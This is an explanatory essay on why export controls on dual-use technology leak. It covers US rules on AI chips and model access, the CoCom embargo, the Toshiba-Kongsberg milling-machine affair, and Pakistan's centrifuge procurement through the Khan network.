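# Export controls on dual-use technology: why they leak, and what their history says about controlling AI chips and models

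## What export controls are and the ways they fail

An export control is a legal requirement to obtain a government licence before sending a listed item abroad or giving a foreign person access to it. Governments have long controlled weapons this way. A harder case is dual-use technology, which means goods, software or know-how with both civilian and military uses. For example, a machine tool that cuts turbine blades for an airliner can also cut them for a fighter. The U.S. Code's title *War and National Defense* (2018) defines the term slightly more broadly, including applications in terrorism, weapons of mass destruction and law enforcement as well as military ones.

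Governments use export controls to try to keep a rival from getting a technology when they doubt they can stop the rival from using it. The controls apply where companies make the technology, before anyone has misused it. Western governments used them against the Soviet bloc through a committee called CoCom, and since 2022 the United States has used them to restrict China's access to the chips that train artificial intelligence (AI) models.

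*AI Export Controls* (Cremean, 2025) describes three branches of the American system. The State Department licenses weapons, the Treasury runs sanctions against named people and countries, and the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) handles dual-use goods under the Export Administration Regulations.

### One shipment, from maker to buyer

Suppose an American company wants to sell 200 servers, each with eight AI chips, from a warehouse in California to a data-centre operator in Malaysia. Its lawyers first check whether US export regulations apply. Under BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, the regulations cover every item in the United States and every item of American origin wherever it is, with a few exclusions. The servers are therefore "subject to" the regulations, but that alone doesn't mean anyone needs a licence.

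Whether an export needs a licence depends first on the control list. The Commerce Control List describes items in technical terms and gives each entry a classification number. Many entries contain a performance threshold, a figure above which an item needs a licence. For AI chips the main figure is total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's peak operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the operation. Exporters must also check the destination, because the same item may go freely to one country and need a licence for another. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) reports that in November 2026 BIS introduced a licence requirement for advanced chips for five countries, including Malaysia.

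An end-user rule restricts sales to particular organisations. The best-known is the Entity List, a US list of foreign organisations to which exports need a licence that BIS usually refuses. An end-use rule restricts sales for particular purposes. Under the November 2026 rule, for example, an exporter needs a licence if it knows that the chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that will provide more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies with headquarters in China or certain other countries. That is about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). If the chips in the example are H100s, the shipment of 1,600 is more than twice the limit. The exporter is expected to keep records of how the data centre checks its own customers. If the data centre will not provide this information, that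 is a warning sign the exporter must resolve before it ships.

End-use and end-user rules can also apply to goods that are not on the control list, so lawyers call them catch-all controls. BIS can also use an "is informed" letter to notify a single company that it now needs a licence for a named transaction, which is much faster than writing a new rule.

If the company does need a licence, it applies to BIS, which consults other departments and may attach conditions. Congress wanted most decisions made within 30 days and forbade any fee. The obligations continue after delivery. Sending the servers on from Malaysia to another country is a "reexport", handing them to a new user inside Malaysia is an "in-country transfer", and either may need its own permission. Under the U.S. Code, a wilful violation carries up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million. Civil fines can reach $300,000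 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater.

The company can also export without shipping anything. If an engineer in its California office shows controlled chip designs to a Chinese colleague, the law treats this as an export to China. Releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the exporting country is called a deemed export. It can happen through a conversation or a look at equipment that reveals how the equipment works. Permanent residents of the United States are exempt. The rule covers technology and source code, the form of a program that people write and read, but not the compiled code that a machine runs.

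### How far American law reaches, and where it stops

Many goods that Washington wants to control never enter the United States. One way it controls them is through their American content. A foreign-made product generally comes under the regulations if controlled American parts make up more than 25 per cent of its value, or more than 10 per cent if it is going to the most heavily embargoed countries. For some items, including certain chip-making machines, any American content can be enough.

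The other way is the foreign direct product rule, which can apply to goods with no American content. It covers goods made abroad with specified American technology or software, and goods from a foreign factory whose essential equipment is itself the product of such technology. A chip factory in Asia that relies on American-designed machines may therefore need a licence from Washington to sell its chips to a customer in a third country. Each version of the rule specifies a product and the destinations or buyers that bring it under American law. The version for chip-making equipment goes further, because it can cover a machine built outside the United States and bound for China if the machine contains even one chip from a factory that used equipment derived from American technology.

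The Export Compliance Training Institute's *Understanding the Foreign Direct Product Rule*, a training company's guide, dates the idea to 1959, but its heavy use is recent. BIS gathered the scattered versions into one section through a notice in the Federal Register (2022), and by April 2026 that section had eleven headings, including Russia, Iran, supercomputers and AI model weights. (Model weights are the numbers an AI model learns in training; anyone with the file and enough computing power can run the model.) Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that BIS removed the heading on weights in November 2026.

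Export regulations generally don't cover technology or software that has been published without restrictions on who may pass it on. Publishing can mean placing it in a library, presenting it at an open conference or posting it on a public website. BIS still controls some published encryption software and files that let a machine make a gun. Fundamental research is also exempt if its results are of the kind that scientists ordinarily publish and the researchers have not agreed to keep any of it secret. A company that keeps its results to itself loses this exemption, so a discovery that a university could export freely can be controlled if it is made in a corporate laboratory.

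US export controls now rest on the Export Control Reform Act, in force since 13 August 2018. *The Export Control Reform Act and Possible New Controls*, by the law firm Akin Gump, attributes the Act to worry about critical technology reaching China and the wish for a permanent legal basis for the regulations, which had relied on the president's emergency economic powers. The Act also required the executive to identify "emerging and foundational" technologies that might need new controls. Before imposing them, officials must consider how far foreign countries have developed the technology, how a control would affect its development in the United States, and whether the control would limit its spread.

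### The chain of control points

A government can intervene at six points between an idea and its use. For AI they look like this:

| Point on the chain | Example | Input or output |
|---|---|---|
| Know-how | chip designs and manufacturing methods | input |
| Production equipment | machines that print circuits on silicon | input |
| Component | an AI chip | input |
| Finished tool | a trained model's weights | input |
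| Access | computing power rented from a foreign data centre | input |
| Use | a cyberattack carried out with a model | output |

An input control restricts what someone needs to create a capability, while an output control applies to what the capability produces or does, whoever made it. Limits on access are input controls because they still determine who gets the capability. The data-centre rule of November 2026 is legally an "end-use" control, but it is an input control in this sense because it withholds computing power. A law against cyberattacks themselves would be an output control, and would apply equally to an attacker who used a Chinese model on Chinese chips.

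The best point on the chain to apply a control depends on the technology. Gallagher, Rand and colleagues (2023) reviewed Cold War and later controls in *The Desirability and Feasibility of Strategic Trade Controls on Emerging Technologies*. They concluded that hardware offers a chokepoint when a critical part has few sources, but that attempts to restrict access to technology that is almost entirely software are likely to fail. They also found that early-stage research, though hard to monitor, is otherwise easier to control than a product already widely sold. But at that stage nobody is sure what the technology will be good for.

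### Six ways a control erodes

Diversion, the most familiar failure, happens when a legally sold item reaches a forbidden user, usually through a third country or a front company. The Malaysian buyer in the example might resell the servers, or might have been acting for someone else all along. Name-based lists make diversion easier. The National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule* (2026) explains that a legally separate subsidiary of a company on the Entity List could traditionally buy as long as it was not listed itself. In September 2025 BIS adopted a rule to extend the restrictions to any foreign firm at least half owned by listed parties. This would still leave a gap, since a listed company can control another firm's board without owning half its shares.

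A control can fail without any smuggling if buyers can get a comparable item from a supplier outside the control. Lawyers call this foreign availability, and Congress conceded in the 2018 Act that unilateral controls generally work less well when it exists. Sometimes the control helps create the supplier. William Reinsch, who once ran American export controls as under secretary of commerce, lists night-vision equipment, communications satellites, high-performance computers, encryption and semiconductors as past examples in CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma*. But such a list cannot show which rivals the controls created and which would have appeared anyway.

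Some technologies can also be copied. Unlike a smuggled machine, a stolen design or file can be duplicated any number of times. Part of an AI model's ability can even be copied without its file, through distillation, in which a developer trains another model on its answers. Physical technologies are harder to copy because drawings alone do not provide the factory or the experienced judgement of the people who run it.

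A control defined by a numerical threshold also becomes outdated as technology improves. Suppose ordinary computers have one-eighth of the performance that requires a licence, and performance doubles every two years. After six years, every ordinary computer reaches the threshold. Officials must then either process licences for goods sold in every shop or raise the threshold, which frees the machines it was originally set to control. Partly for this reason, Congress called for the control lists to be updated regularly, but an update that merely follows the market also loosens the control.

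Access without transfer means using controlled goods where they are. A Chinese company that cannot import advanced chips may rent time on the same chips in another country, so only data crosses a border. The rule BIS issued in November 2026 targets this practice, but it permits access below the 12 million TPP limit and exempts commercial recommender systems, which suggest products or posts. After the US government's June 2026 order against two models made by the AI company Anthropic, there was a dispute over whether using a finished model over the internet is an export at all.

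Finally, governments give controls up, because exporters lose revenue under them and a foreign government may offer something in return. BIS suspended the half-ownership rule of September 2025 within two months, under a deal in which Beijing suspended its own restrictions on rare-earth minerals. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) describes a further extension, for which BIS gave no substantive public reason. The rule may have been worth more to Washington as a bargaining chip than in force, though probably not to exporters trying to plan their compliance.

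### Stopping, delaying and making dearer

Whether a leaking control has failed depends on what it was meant to do. The strictest test is whether it stopped the target from acquiring the capability at all. A control that fails this test may still have delayed the capability by several years, or forced the target to pay smugglers' prices, settle for worse equipment or use scarce engineers to reinvent what others could buy. Gallagher and colleagues judge that attempts at denial after the Cold War "slowed but rarely stopped" determined seekers of dual-use capabilities. That record is poor by the strictest test but may be good if the aim was delay, depending on what the controlling side did with the time.

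The tests need different evidence. An acquired weapon or a working factory shows that a control did not stop the target. Delay is harder to measure because someone must estimate when the target would have succeeded without the control. Cost is visible where smuggled goods have a market price, but that price leaves out the expense of building a domestic industry. The tests can also conflict over time. Gallagher and colleagues found that denial spurred indigenous development, so a control that delays a target by five years may also help create a supplier that later controls cannot affect.

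The failures of export controls are also easier to find in the historical record than the successes. A failure may leave a court case, an intercepted shipment or a rival product, while a success may be a purchase that never took place or a programme that a government abandoned for lack of parts, which are less often written about. The phrase "determined" seekers has the same bias because it leaves out countries that gave up when they couldn't get parts. Undetected smuggling causes some error in the other direction because it looks like success. The well-documented cases are therefore not a random sample, and the share that ended badly is not an estimate of how often export controls fail. They are better evidence of how controls fail and how long they work before that.

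## The Western embargo on the Soviet bloc, 1949–1994

In 1949 the United States and its allies set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) to keep militarily useful technology from the Soviet bloc, and they ran it for 45 years. Japan and every NATO country except Iceland eventually belonged, and Australia joined in 1989 as the seventeenth member. CoCom was not based on a treaty. Lind and Mastanduno (2025), in *Hard Then, Harder Now*, call it a "gentlemen's agreement", which suited governments that wanted to play down their discrimination against Soviet trade.

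### How CoCom worked

Officials met regularly in Paris to negotiate three lists, covering weapons, nuclear items and dual-use industrial goods. The industrial list caused most of the arguments. It covered computers, telecommunications, metalworking machinery and power-generating equipment, often with a performance threshold. Every member had to consent to any change. Each government then wrote the agreed lists into its own law, issued its own licences and prosecuted its own exporters. CoCom had no inspectors and could not punish a company or a member state.

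Members could also ask for exceptions. If a French company wanted to sell a listed machine to a Soviet car factory, France could argue in Paris that the machine no longer mattered militarily or was unlikely to end up in military use. The sale could go ahead if no member objected. Lind and Mastanduno report that there were thousands of exceptions each year during the détente of the 1970s. The United States often sought them. The Nixon administration let an American company, Bryant Grinder, sell the Soviets precision machines for making ball bearings. The sale probably helped Soviet engineers improve missile guidance. As the Americans asked for more exceptions, the other members did too, and some sold without asking.

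The rules were also weak once goods had left a member country. Galeev and Sastry note in *The Cold War History of Export Controls* that only the United States controlled re-exports. A trader could therefore buy a listed machine from another member, ship it to a neutral country and send it on to Moscow with less legal risk.

After Chinese troops entered the Korean War in 1950, CoCom's members agreed to withhold goods from China that they would still sell to the Soviet Union, and in 1952 they created a sister committee, ChinCom, to run the stricter list. Galeev and Sastry describe ChinCom as a punishment for China's part in the war, whereas CoCom was meant for a long competition with a superpower. The extra restrictions became hard to defend after the 1953 armistice, since the Soviet Union could buy the same goods and pass them on. In May 1957 Britain announced that it would apply the Soviet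 list to China as well, and other members soon followed. The United States kept its own, much wider embargo on China until the early 1970s but could not make its allies do the same.

### What Soviet collectors obtained

The most detailed account of how technology got through the embargo is the Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology* (1985), a public assessment based on Soviet records that Western governments had obtained. It names no author, but it probably came from the CIA. Robert Gates, then the agency's head of analysis, hinted at this in *Letter to (Sanitized) from Robert M. Gates*, where he told the recipient of a copy that the graphics and style might look familiar.

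The assessment describes two Soviet programmes. In one, weapons designers in twelve industries asked for particular Western documents or equipment. The Military Industrial Commission, which oversaw Soviet arms production, listed their requests, set a maximum price for each item and assigned it to the KGB, military intelligence or another collector. The Commission had about half a billion roubles a year to spend, which the American analysts valued at $1.4 billion. One request from the 1970s was for manuals for IBM's 370 computers, the model for the Soviet Ryad series. The KGB's technology branch, Directorate T, had about 1,000 officers, nearly 300 of them abroad.

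The other programme bought production equipment in bulk, mostly through private traders who worked for a fee or commission. The analysts counted more than 300 firms in over 30 countries. Richard Mueller, a West German, had more than 75 companies at one time. In 1983 he bought seven large American VAX computers through front companies in South Africa and West Germany and tried to send them to the Soviet Union, where engineers wanted to use them to design chips. Swedish and West German authorities seized much of the shipment.

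Between 1976 and 1980 the first programme alone brought in more than 30,000 pieces of equipment and 400,000 documents. Over about ten years the bulk buyers acquired at least 2,500 major pieces of equipment for making microelectronics. According to the assessment, this was largely why the West's lead in microelectronics shrank from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years in the mid-1980s. Lind and Mastanduno trace the estimate to the Farewell documents. Vladimir Vetrov, a Directorate T officer code-named "Farewell", passed the directorate's files to French intelligence in the early 1980s.

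These sources draw on Soviet agencies' own paperwork, so they are unusually good on what the agencies sought and received, but they are weaker on how much it helped. The assessment's best-known figure is that over 5,000 Soviet military research projects a year benefited from Western technology. But the Los Angeles Times (1985) reported a breakdown by Caspar Weinberger, the defence secretary, in which the technology did no more than raise the "technical levels" of 66 per cent of the projects, and shortened or eliminated research stages in 27 per cent. The estimates of money saved came from Soviet managers, who tended to inflate them, although the American analysts still thought the totals conservative. The analysts also found that the Soviet Union still took about as long to field a new weapon, though the weapons were better.

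About 90 per cent of the documents were unclassified, and most of those had no export or commercial restrictions. A stricter embargo could not have stopped Soviet engineers from reading them. The Defense Department published the assessment while it was pressing for tighter controls, which is a reason to treat its choice of examples with some care.

### The Bucy report and the turn to know-how

By the mid-1970s some American officials suspected that CoCom was controlling the wrong things. The Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, set up a task force on technology exports under J. Fred Bucy, an executive at the chip maker Texas Instruments. The task force's conclusions became known as the Bucy report (Defense Science Board, 1976).

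Bucy's task force argued that a finished product matters less than the ability to make it. A country that buys a computer has one machine that will be out of date in a few years, but if it learns how to design and manufacture computers, it can make thousands and improve them. The task force defined technology as the specific know-how needed to design and manufacture a product, and wrote that "technology is not science and it is not products." On this view, a government should worry most about turnkey factories, training and technical help, and less about finished goods.

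On its own, this could have shortened the lists. But the task force also wanted to control some computers in ordinary commercial use, because widespread computing would increase the "cultural preparedness" of Soviet society to exploit advanced technology. That argument could justify controlling almost any modern machine, since people learn something by using it.

The Pentagon adopted the know-how approach as interim policy in 1977, and Congress wrote it into the Export Administration Act of 1979. Officials then compiled a Militarily Critical Technologies List covering fifteen broad fields, including software, sensors, computer networks and directed energy. Product controls stayed in place. Lind and Mastanduno conclude that the new emphasis widened American controls and led Washington to press its allies to widen theirs. In the 1980s the Pentagon still insisted on controlling personal computers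 that anyone could buy in a shop.

The evidence from 1985 counted against part of Bucy's argument. Most of the requests that Soviet ministries had filed under "technology" were for hardware alone. Their engineers took the equipment apart to copy its design, or put it straight into a production line. They copied Intel's 8080A microprocessor so closely that they kept its number in the name of their version. The analysts concluded that protecting dual-use products was just as important as protecting the know-how behind them. Bucy's distinction is more useful for production equipment, because a stolen chip tester, though itself a product, could improve every chip that a factory made afterwards.

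### Toshiba and Kongsberg

CoCom's most notorious leak involved machines of that kind. In autumn 1979 Tekmashimport, a Soviet trade organisation, asked Wako Koeki, a small Japanese trading firm, to find a supplier of computer-controlled milling machines. Wicken (1988) reconstructs the deal in *Stille propell i storpolitisk storm*, a study for the Norwegian Institute for Defence Studies. Wako Koeki's Moscow representative, Hitori Kumagai, found Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of the Toshiba electronics group. The subsidiary agreed to supply four machines for about $17 million. Each was two storeys high and could cut a ship's propeller up to 11 metres across.

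The machines could move along nine axes at once. An axis is a direction in which a machine can slide or turn the cutting tool or workpiece, and more axes allow more complicated curves, such as those of a propeller blade. The Soviet buyers wanted the controllers, the computers that direct these movements, to come from Kongsberg Våpenfabrikk, a Norwegian state-owned arms maker. They told both companies that they required equipment of a quality that was illegal to export to the Soviet Union. Kongsberg signed its contract in April 1981. Wicken values it at about $2 million, while King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014) gives $10.4 million.

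CoCom allowed the sale of controllers that could handle only two axes at a time. Kongsberg therefore told the Norwegian authorities that it was selling a two-axis version of its controller, and Toshiba Machine told the Japanese trade ministry that its machines were a permitted two-axis model for an electricity utility in Leningrad. Both companies got approval. Neither country's customs officers were equipped to check what a machine could do, so they relied on the papers. The machines went to Leningrad's Baltic shipyard, where Toshiba and Kongsberg staff helped to install them. In 1983 Toshiba Machine sold four more propeller-milling machines, with five axes each, for $10.7 million and disguised them as drilling machines.

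Toshiba Machine had turned down earlier Soviet requests. According to Lind and Mastanduno, it changed its mind after learning that French firms were selling similar machines in breach of the rules. The French later defended those sales by saying that the machines were only "slightly above" the limits and that CoCom didn't work very well anyway.

Accounts differ on how the sale came to light. In Wicken's account, Kumagai lost his job and allegedly demanded money from Toshiba for his silence. When the company refused, he wrote to CoCom in December 1985. King's College London also records a version in which the Pentagon noticed that Soviet submarines had become quieter and traced the change back to the sale. Both may be partly true. *The Toshiba Case* (1990), a CIA analyst's memoir, dates the first American intelligence to the first half of 1986, after Kumagai's letter.

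It took Washington another year to get Japan to act. When American officials raised the violation in 1986, Tokyo denied it. They returned in December with better evidence, which Tokyo also rejected, relying on information from Toshiba. Japan opened an investigation only after the American press took up the story in the spring of 1987, and it admitted the violation that summer. Toshiba later hired a New York law firm to investigate. Time's *Beware Of Machines in Disguise* reported that the firm found that records had been burned and whistleblowers stifled.

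Congress reacted fiercely, partly because the United States had a large trade deficit with Japan. One member smashed a Toshiba radio in public. Both houses voted for sanctions in mid-1987, but the Reagan administration opposed them and argued that it would be better to repair CoCom with the allies. Then the CIA found strong but inconclusive evidence that the parent company had itself been passing microelectronics technology to Eastern Europe since at least 1979. This weakened Japan's main argument that a subsidiary had acted alone. Tokyo denied the allegation. Congress passed the sanctions in August 1988 as part of a trade law. For three years, the law barred imports from Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg's trading company and kept both parent companies out of most federal contracts. Galeev and Sastry write that the White House completely banned Toshiba's products, but the sanctions came from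 Congress and were narrower than that.

Japan and Norway also punished the companies. Japan banned Toshiba Machine from exporting to communist countries for a year, at an estimated cost of over $100 million, and Norway closed Kongsberg's trading company and charged its manager. Japan also revised its export-control procedures, which years of American complaints about lax enforcement had not persuaded it to do. The affair is still the usual comparison for a serious leak, and the press made it again in November 2026 when reporting on Nvidia.

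The machines may have made Soviet submarines quieter, but this is much less certain than the political reaction suggested. The claim is plausible because a more accurately cut blade disturbs the water less. It would also explain why the Soviet buyers insisted on nine axes when they could have bought two-axis machines legally. King's College London reports two larger claims only as allegations: that the submarines became twenty times quieter, and that the sale cost the US Navy between $1 billion and $100 billion. The cost range is too wide to be a useful estimate.

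The dates cast doubt on these claims. Toshiba Machine had only two of the machines running by December 1983, while the Soviet navy had been bringing quieter submarines into service since the late 1970s. Propellers are also only one source of noise, along with pumps, gears and water flowing over the hull. The September 1985 assessment, which appeared before Kumagai wrote his letter, already listed Western signal analysers among the equipment that Soviet engineers had obtained for quieting submarines. American officials also had reasons to stress the damage. The CIA analyst recalls that many people in the Defense Department used and leaked the findings to argue for more submarine spending. The machines probably helped a quieting programme that was already under way, but nobody has publicly shown how much of the improvement they caused.

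### What the embargo cost American companies

Early in 1987, shortly before Congress took up the Toshiba case, a panel of the National Academies published a study of export controls, which estimated that they cost American exporters $9.3 billion a year. The panel's chairman was Lew Allen, a former Air Force chief of staff, and its members included a former defence secretary and a former deputy director of the CIA, so it did not simply represent exporters. *Export Controls Industrial Policy in Reverse*, a critique of the system that cites this figure, argues that the long-run cost was far higher, because the controls restricted the newest products most, and American companies had their greatest advantage in those products.

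The estimate is very uncertain because, as the National Academies acknowledged, the categories on the control list did not match those in American trade statistics, so nobody could look up how exports of controlled goods had changed. The benefits were just as hard to measure. The Los Angeles Times' *High-Tech Sale Curbs Found to Sap Jobs, Funds*, which described a draft of the study, reported that members of the panel doubted the Pentagon's claims that controls had saved billions in defence spending. The draft concluded that stringent controls helped national security only where the United States was the sole country with the technology, and that such cases were becoming rarer. Where other countries also had the technology, a European or Japanese competitor mostly made the sale that the United States had refused.

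### Did the embargo hold Soviet technology back?

Lind and Mastanduno draw three lessons from CoCom as a warning about today's controls on China: control lists grow, the target gets key technologies anyway, and the controls set allies against one another. Galeev and Sastry accept that enforcement was poor but still conclude that, "for all intents and purposes, it worked". They point out that Soviet computers hardly sold even within the Eastern bloc.

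The claim that lists grow fits the later years best. The lists grew when fear of the Soviet Union rose, but they could also shrink. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979, American politicians were angry to learn that the invading troops were using trucks from a Soviet factory with Western equipment, and Washington pressed its allies for tighter limits even on personal computers. The early lists had also been very broad, and for a time included typewriters, but the allies cut them back during the 1950s. Lind and Mastanduno themselves think CoCom worked reasonably well in the 1960s with a narrow list.

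Relations among the allies were worst in 1982. After Poland's communist government declared martial law, the Reagan administration extended American sanctions to European companies supplying a Soviet gas pipeline. Margaret Thatcher spoke of being "deeply wounded by a friend", and European governments told their companies to fulfil the contracts. They were defying an American addition to the embargo, not the lists the allies had agreed in Paris, and CoCom lasted another twelve years. Cheating such as the French machine sales did more direct damage to the shared controls.

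The evidence on whether the controls kept key technologies from the Soviet Union is mixed. About three-quarters of the acquisitions that Soviet officials valued most were probably under some form of Western control, so controls failed to stop them. Yet in a typical year Soviet collectors fully or partly met only about a third of the requests they received, which the American analysts took as a sign that Western controls and security were having an effect. That share is only a rough measure of the controls' effect, because some requests may have been unrealistic and Western companies' own secrecy protected many items that CoCom never listed. The number of requests was also growing by about 15 per cent a year, which suggests that the collectors' customers were satisfied enough to keep asking.

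If Western technology was valuable to Soviet industry, losing access to some of it must have hurt. The CIA's *Declassification Review of NIE 11-12-83, Volumes I and II* contains a 1983 American intelligence estimate that Western technology was a major factor in Soviet progress in microelectronics and computers. Maurice Mountain, who had directed the Pentagon's export controls, estimated in 1978 that the controls contributed to an American lead in electronics of two to five years. Mountain was judging his own work, but the economist Philip Hanson, who was not, also thought the embargo had "probably" delayed Soviet military progress.

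Soviet industry had trouble using and learning from even the technology it did obtain, which an embargo cannot explain. Factory managers earned rewards for meeting production quotas, and installing an unfamiliar process put the quota at risk. Suppliers in different industries had few direct links with one another. Soviet agencies also competed for the same imports. Galeev and Sastry found a truck factory, military plants, the state tourist company and the Olympic committee all pursuing the same IBM computer. Hanson found similar trouble in the chemical industry, where Soviet enterprises imported Western equipment but remained dependent on it. In one case, the managers made a British supplier rewrite the instruction "open valve A" to specify using both hands, the direction and the number of turns.

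The Soviet strategy of copying added to the delay. By the time engineers had reproduced a Western chip and built a factory for it, Western companies had moved on to a better one. Analysts in 1985 expected the delay to grow, because copying a chip meant tracing its connections and working out how it was made, and newer chips had hundreds of thousands of connections. But they judged Soviet technology in tanks, artillery and surface-to-air missiles to be roughly equal to the West's or slightly better. The same embargo covered the whole country, so much of the difference must come from the priority Moscow gave to weapons and the faster pace of change in electronics.

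Lind and Mastanduno conclude that the Soviet Union "was thwarted less by CoCom than by itself". Soviet weaknesses probably did matter more than the embargo, but they also made the embargo more effective. Soviet industry produced few innovations, so it depended on a steady supply of foreign ones, and each refusal or delay did more damage as a result. An embargo of the same strength would have done less to a country that could improve on what it bought or stole. The best case for CoCom is therefore that it added some years to a lag that would have existed anyway. No one can say exactly how many, because there is no comparable case of a Soviet Union that traded freely with the West.

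CoCom's members dissolved it in March 1994, a little over two years after the Soviet Union broke up. Its looser successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, names no target country and lets each member decide what to sell.

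## Uranium centrifuges and the Khan network, 1974–2004

Nuclear weapons should be an easy case for input controls. Wood, Glaser and Kemp explain in *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation* (2008) that the hardest step in building one is producing the fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that sustains the explosion. A state can make plutonium in a reactor and then separate it from the used fuel (reprocessing), or it can increase the share of the isotope uranium-235 in uranium (enrichment). A gas centrifuge enriches uranium by spinning it in gas form at high speed. In the 1970s only a small group of industrial countries sold specialised equipment for either route.

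In 1960, American officials doubted that secrecy would be enough. Atomic Energy Commission staff advised that classifying centrifuge research could only limit the spread of the latest advances, and they also wanted safeguards on centrifuge exports and controls on the uranium trade (National Security Archive, *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk*). From that year, Washington worked with the Dutch, British and West German governments to keep the technology secret (Burr 2019, *Maintain Impediments*).

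### What the suppliers agreed after India's test

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 allowed members to sell nuclear equipment to states without nuclear weapons only under safeguards, the inspections and accounting that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. The treaty did not define the equipment, so a committee of exporters led by Claude Zangger, a Swiss professor, compiled a "trigger list" of items whose sale required safeguards. France, a major exporter, had refused to sign the treaty and did not take part.

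India set off a nuclear explosion in May 1974, shortly before the committee finished its work. Canada had supplied the reactor that helped produce the plutonium, and the United States had supplied the reactor's heavy water. The National Security Archive's *Declassified Documents Show Henry Kissinger's Major Role in the 1974 Initiative* (2014) recounts that Kissinger, then secretary of state, admitted to Canada's foreign minister that American safeguards had been "lousy" too, and authorised secret talks among the main exporters. These talks led to the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) in 1975. Unlike CoCom, an alliance against Moscow, the NSG had the Soviet Union as a founding member, because neither superpower wanted more countries to have the bomb.

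French officials feared that the group would look like a cartel of nuclear "haves", and agreed to join only after Kissinger promised that it would decide by consensus. As a result, the group could not agree to require "full-scope" safeguards, under which a buyer opens all its nuclear activities to inspection. The rules were voluntary, and George Vest, one of Kissinger's officials, wrote that they closed many loopholes but could not prevent "indigenous" development of nuclear weapons.

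Fifteen governments accepted the guidelines in 1977, and the group then did not meet for more than thirteen years. In *The Nuclear Suppliers Group*, Strulak (1993), a Polish diplomat who chaired the group's 1992 meeting, blames the commercial interests of suppliers who did not want stricter conditions. He points out that governments from both East and West tried to revive the group during those years, so the Cold War was not the main obstacle. The trigger list still covered only specifically nuclear goods and left out dual-use equipment, even when a centrifuge plant could not run without it.

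### How Pakistan got its centrifuges

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani scientist with access to centrifuge technology in the Netherlands, stole plans belonging to Urenco, a European nuclear fuel consortium, and took them to Pakistan. According to Montgomery's *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies*, the plans were incomplete and inaccurate, and Urenco had abandoned the design before Khan stole it. The plans also did not explain why the designers had chosen particular materials and dimensions. Pakistan did not have the industry to make everything itself, so its agents turned to suppliers abroad.

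Much of what Pakistan's buyers bought was legal to sell because they looked for "gray area" goods, which had civilian uses or fell outside the definitions on the trigger list. In 1978 British officials discovered that Pakistan was trying to buy inverters, a type of electrical equipment, from an American company's British operation. Britain banned the export of inverters and asked other suppliers to do the same. The National Security Archive (2011) reports that the United States formally protested to twelve governments that November, in the first of about 300 such messages over three years.

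Most governments promised to be careful, but few had rules that covered the goods. Swedish officials worried about how to control items that were on no list. A West German diplomat was confident that his country's controls were "more than adequate", although Pakistan had already made significant purchases there. *Pages 35-36 from FCO 96959* (2023) summarises a letter of August 1979 in which Douglas Hurd, a British Foreign Office minister, argued for keeping export controls to a minimum to help the economy. He noted that only the United States had gone along with Britain's centrifuge controls to any great extent, but he still thought delaying Pakistan was worthwhile because it allowed time for a political solution.

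Pakistan also had help from China, which was outside the suppliers' group, so protests to Western governments could not have prevented it. Unredacted's *The China-Pakistan Nuclear Connection Revealed* (2009) describes an exchange in which Pakistani experts helped China with its lagging enrichment programme and China provided uranium in the gaseous form that centrifuges use.

By December 1978 the CIA was warning that Pakistan "may succeed in acquiring the main missing components" for a centrifuge plant. The United States cut off economic and military aid in April 1979, and Khan later claimed that his plant at Kahuta was producing weapon-grade uranium by 1982, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. The US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency claimed that the tighter controls had caused a "two-year delay", in a National Security Archive text that Malik reposted in *US & British Tried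 to Delay the Pakistani Nuclear Programme* (2011). The agency was not neutral, and Khan had reasons to boast. But if both were roughly right, the controls added two years to a programme of about six, a substantial delay given that they started late and leaked badly.

Hurd's political solution never came. The Reagan administration tried to discourage Pakistan from testing a bomb by offering it a closer relationship, while continuing to press suppliers. Pakistan kept enriching uranium and tested nuclear weapons in 1998, after India did.

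Denial worked better against Pakistan's plutonium route than against its centrifuge programme. France had begun building a reprocessing plant at Chashma but cancelled the contract in 1978, partly under American pressure. Pakistan tried to finish the plant alone and struggled. By one account the French left an "empty shell", and it stayed that way for decades. The plant depended heavily on one supplier, whereas the centrifuge programme could buy separate parts from dozens of companies.

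### Iraq and the dual-use list

The suppliers finally acted after the 1991 Gulf War, when it emerged how far Iraq's secret nuclear programme had advanced. Iraq belonged to the NPT and had accepted its inspections. The Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Why were the NSG Part 2 Guidelines created?* explains that much of the programme consisted of buying dual-use goods that the guidelines did not cover and using them to build items on the trigger list. Many of the group's members had sold Iraq those goods.

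The group met again in March 1991, and a year later its 27 members adopted a second list, of some 65 dual-use items. They agreed not to export these items for use in nuclear explosives or unsafeguarded nuclear plants, or where there was an "unacceptable risk" of diversion to either. They also agreed at last to demand full-scope safeguards before making significant new sales of specifically nuclear goods. The rule for dual-use goods is milder. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) at a Glance*, only the activity or facility receiving the import must be under safeguards. Britain had wanted the group to list dual-use goods in 1978, but members agreed to do so only in 1992, after the Gulf War.

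### The network turns to selling

By then Khan had begun using the network that had supplied Pakistan to sell centrifuge technology to other governments. *Understanding Clandestine Nuclear Procurement Networks* (Fitzpatrick, 2007) describes a loose web of at least 30 foreign companies and middlemen in several countries. Fitzpatrick, who edited a long study of the network for the International Institute for Strategic Studies in London, concludes that the Pakistani state authorised and paid for Khan's purchases for its own programme, but that the later sales to Libya were almost entirely private business.

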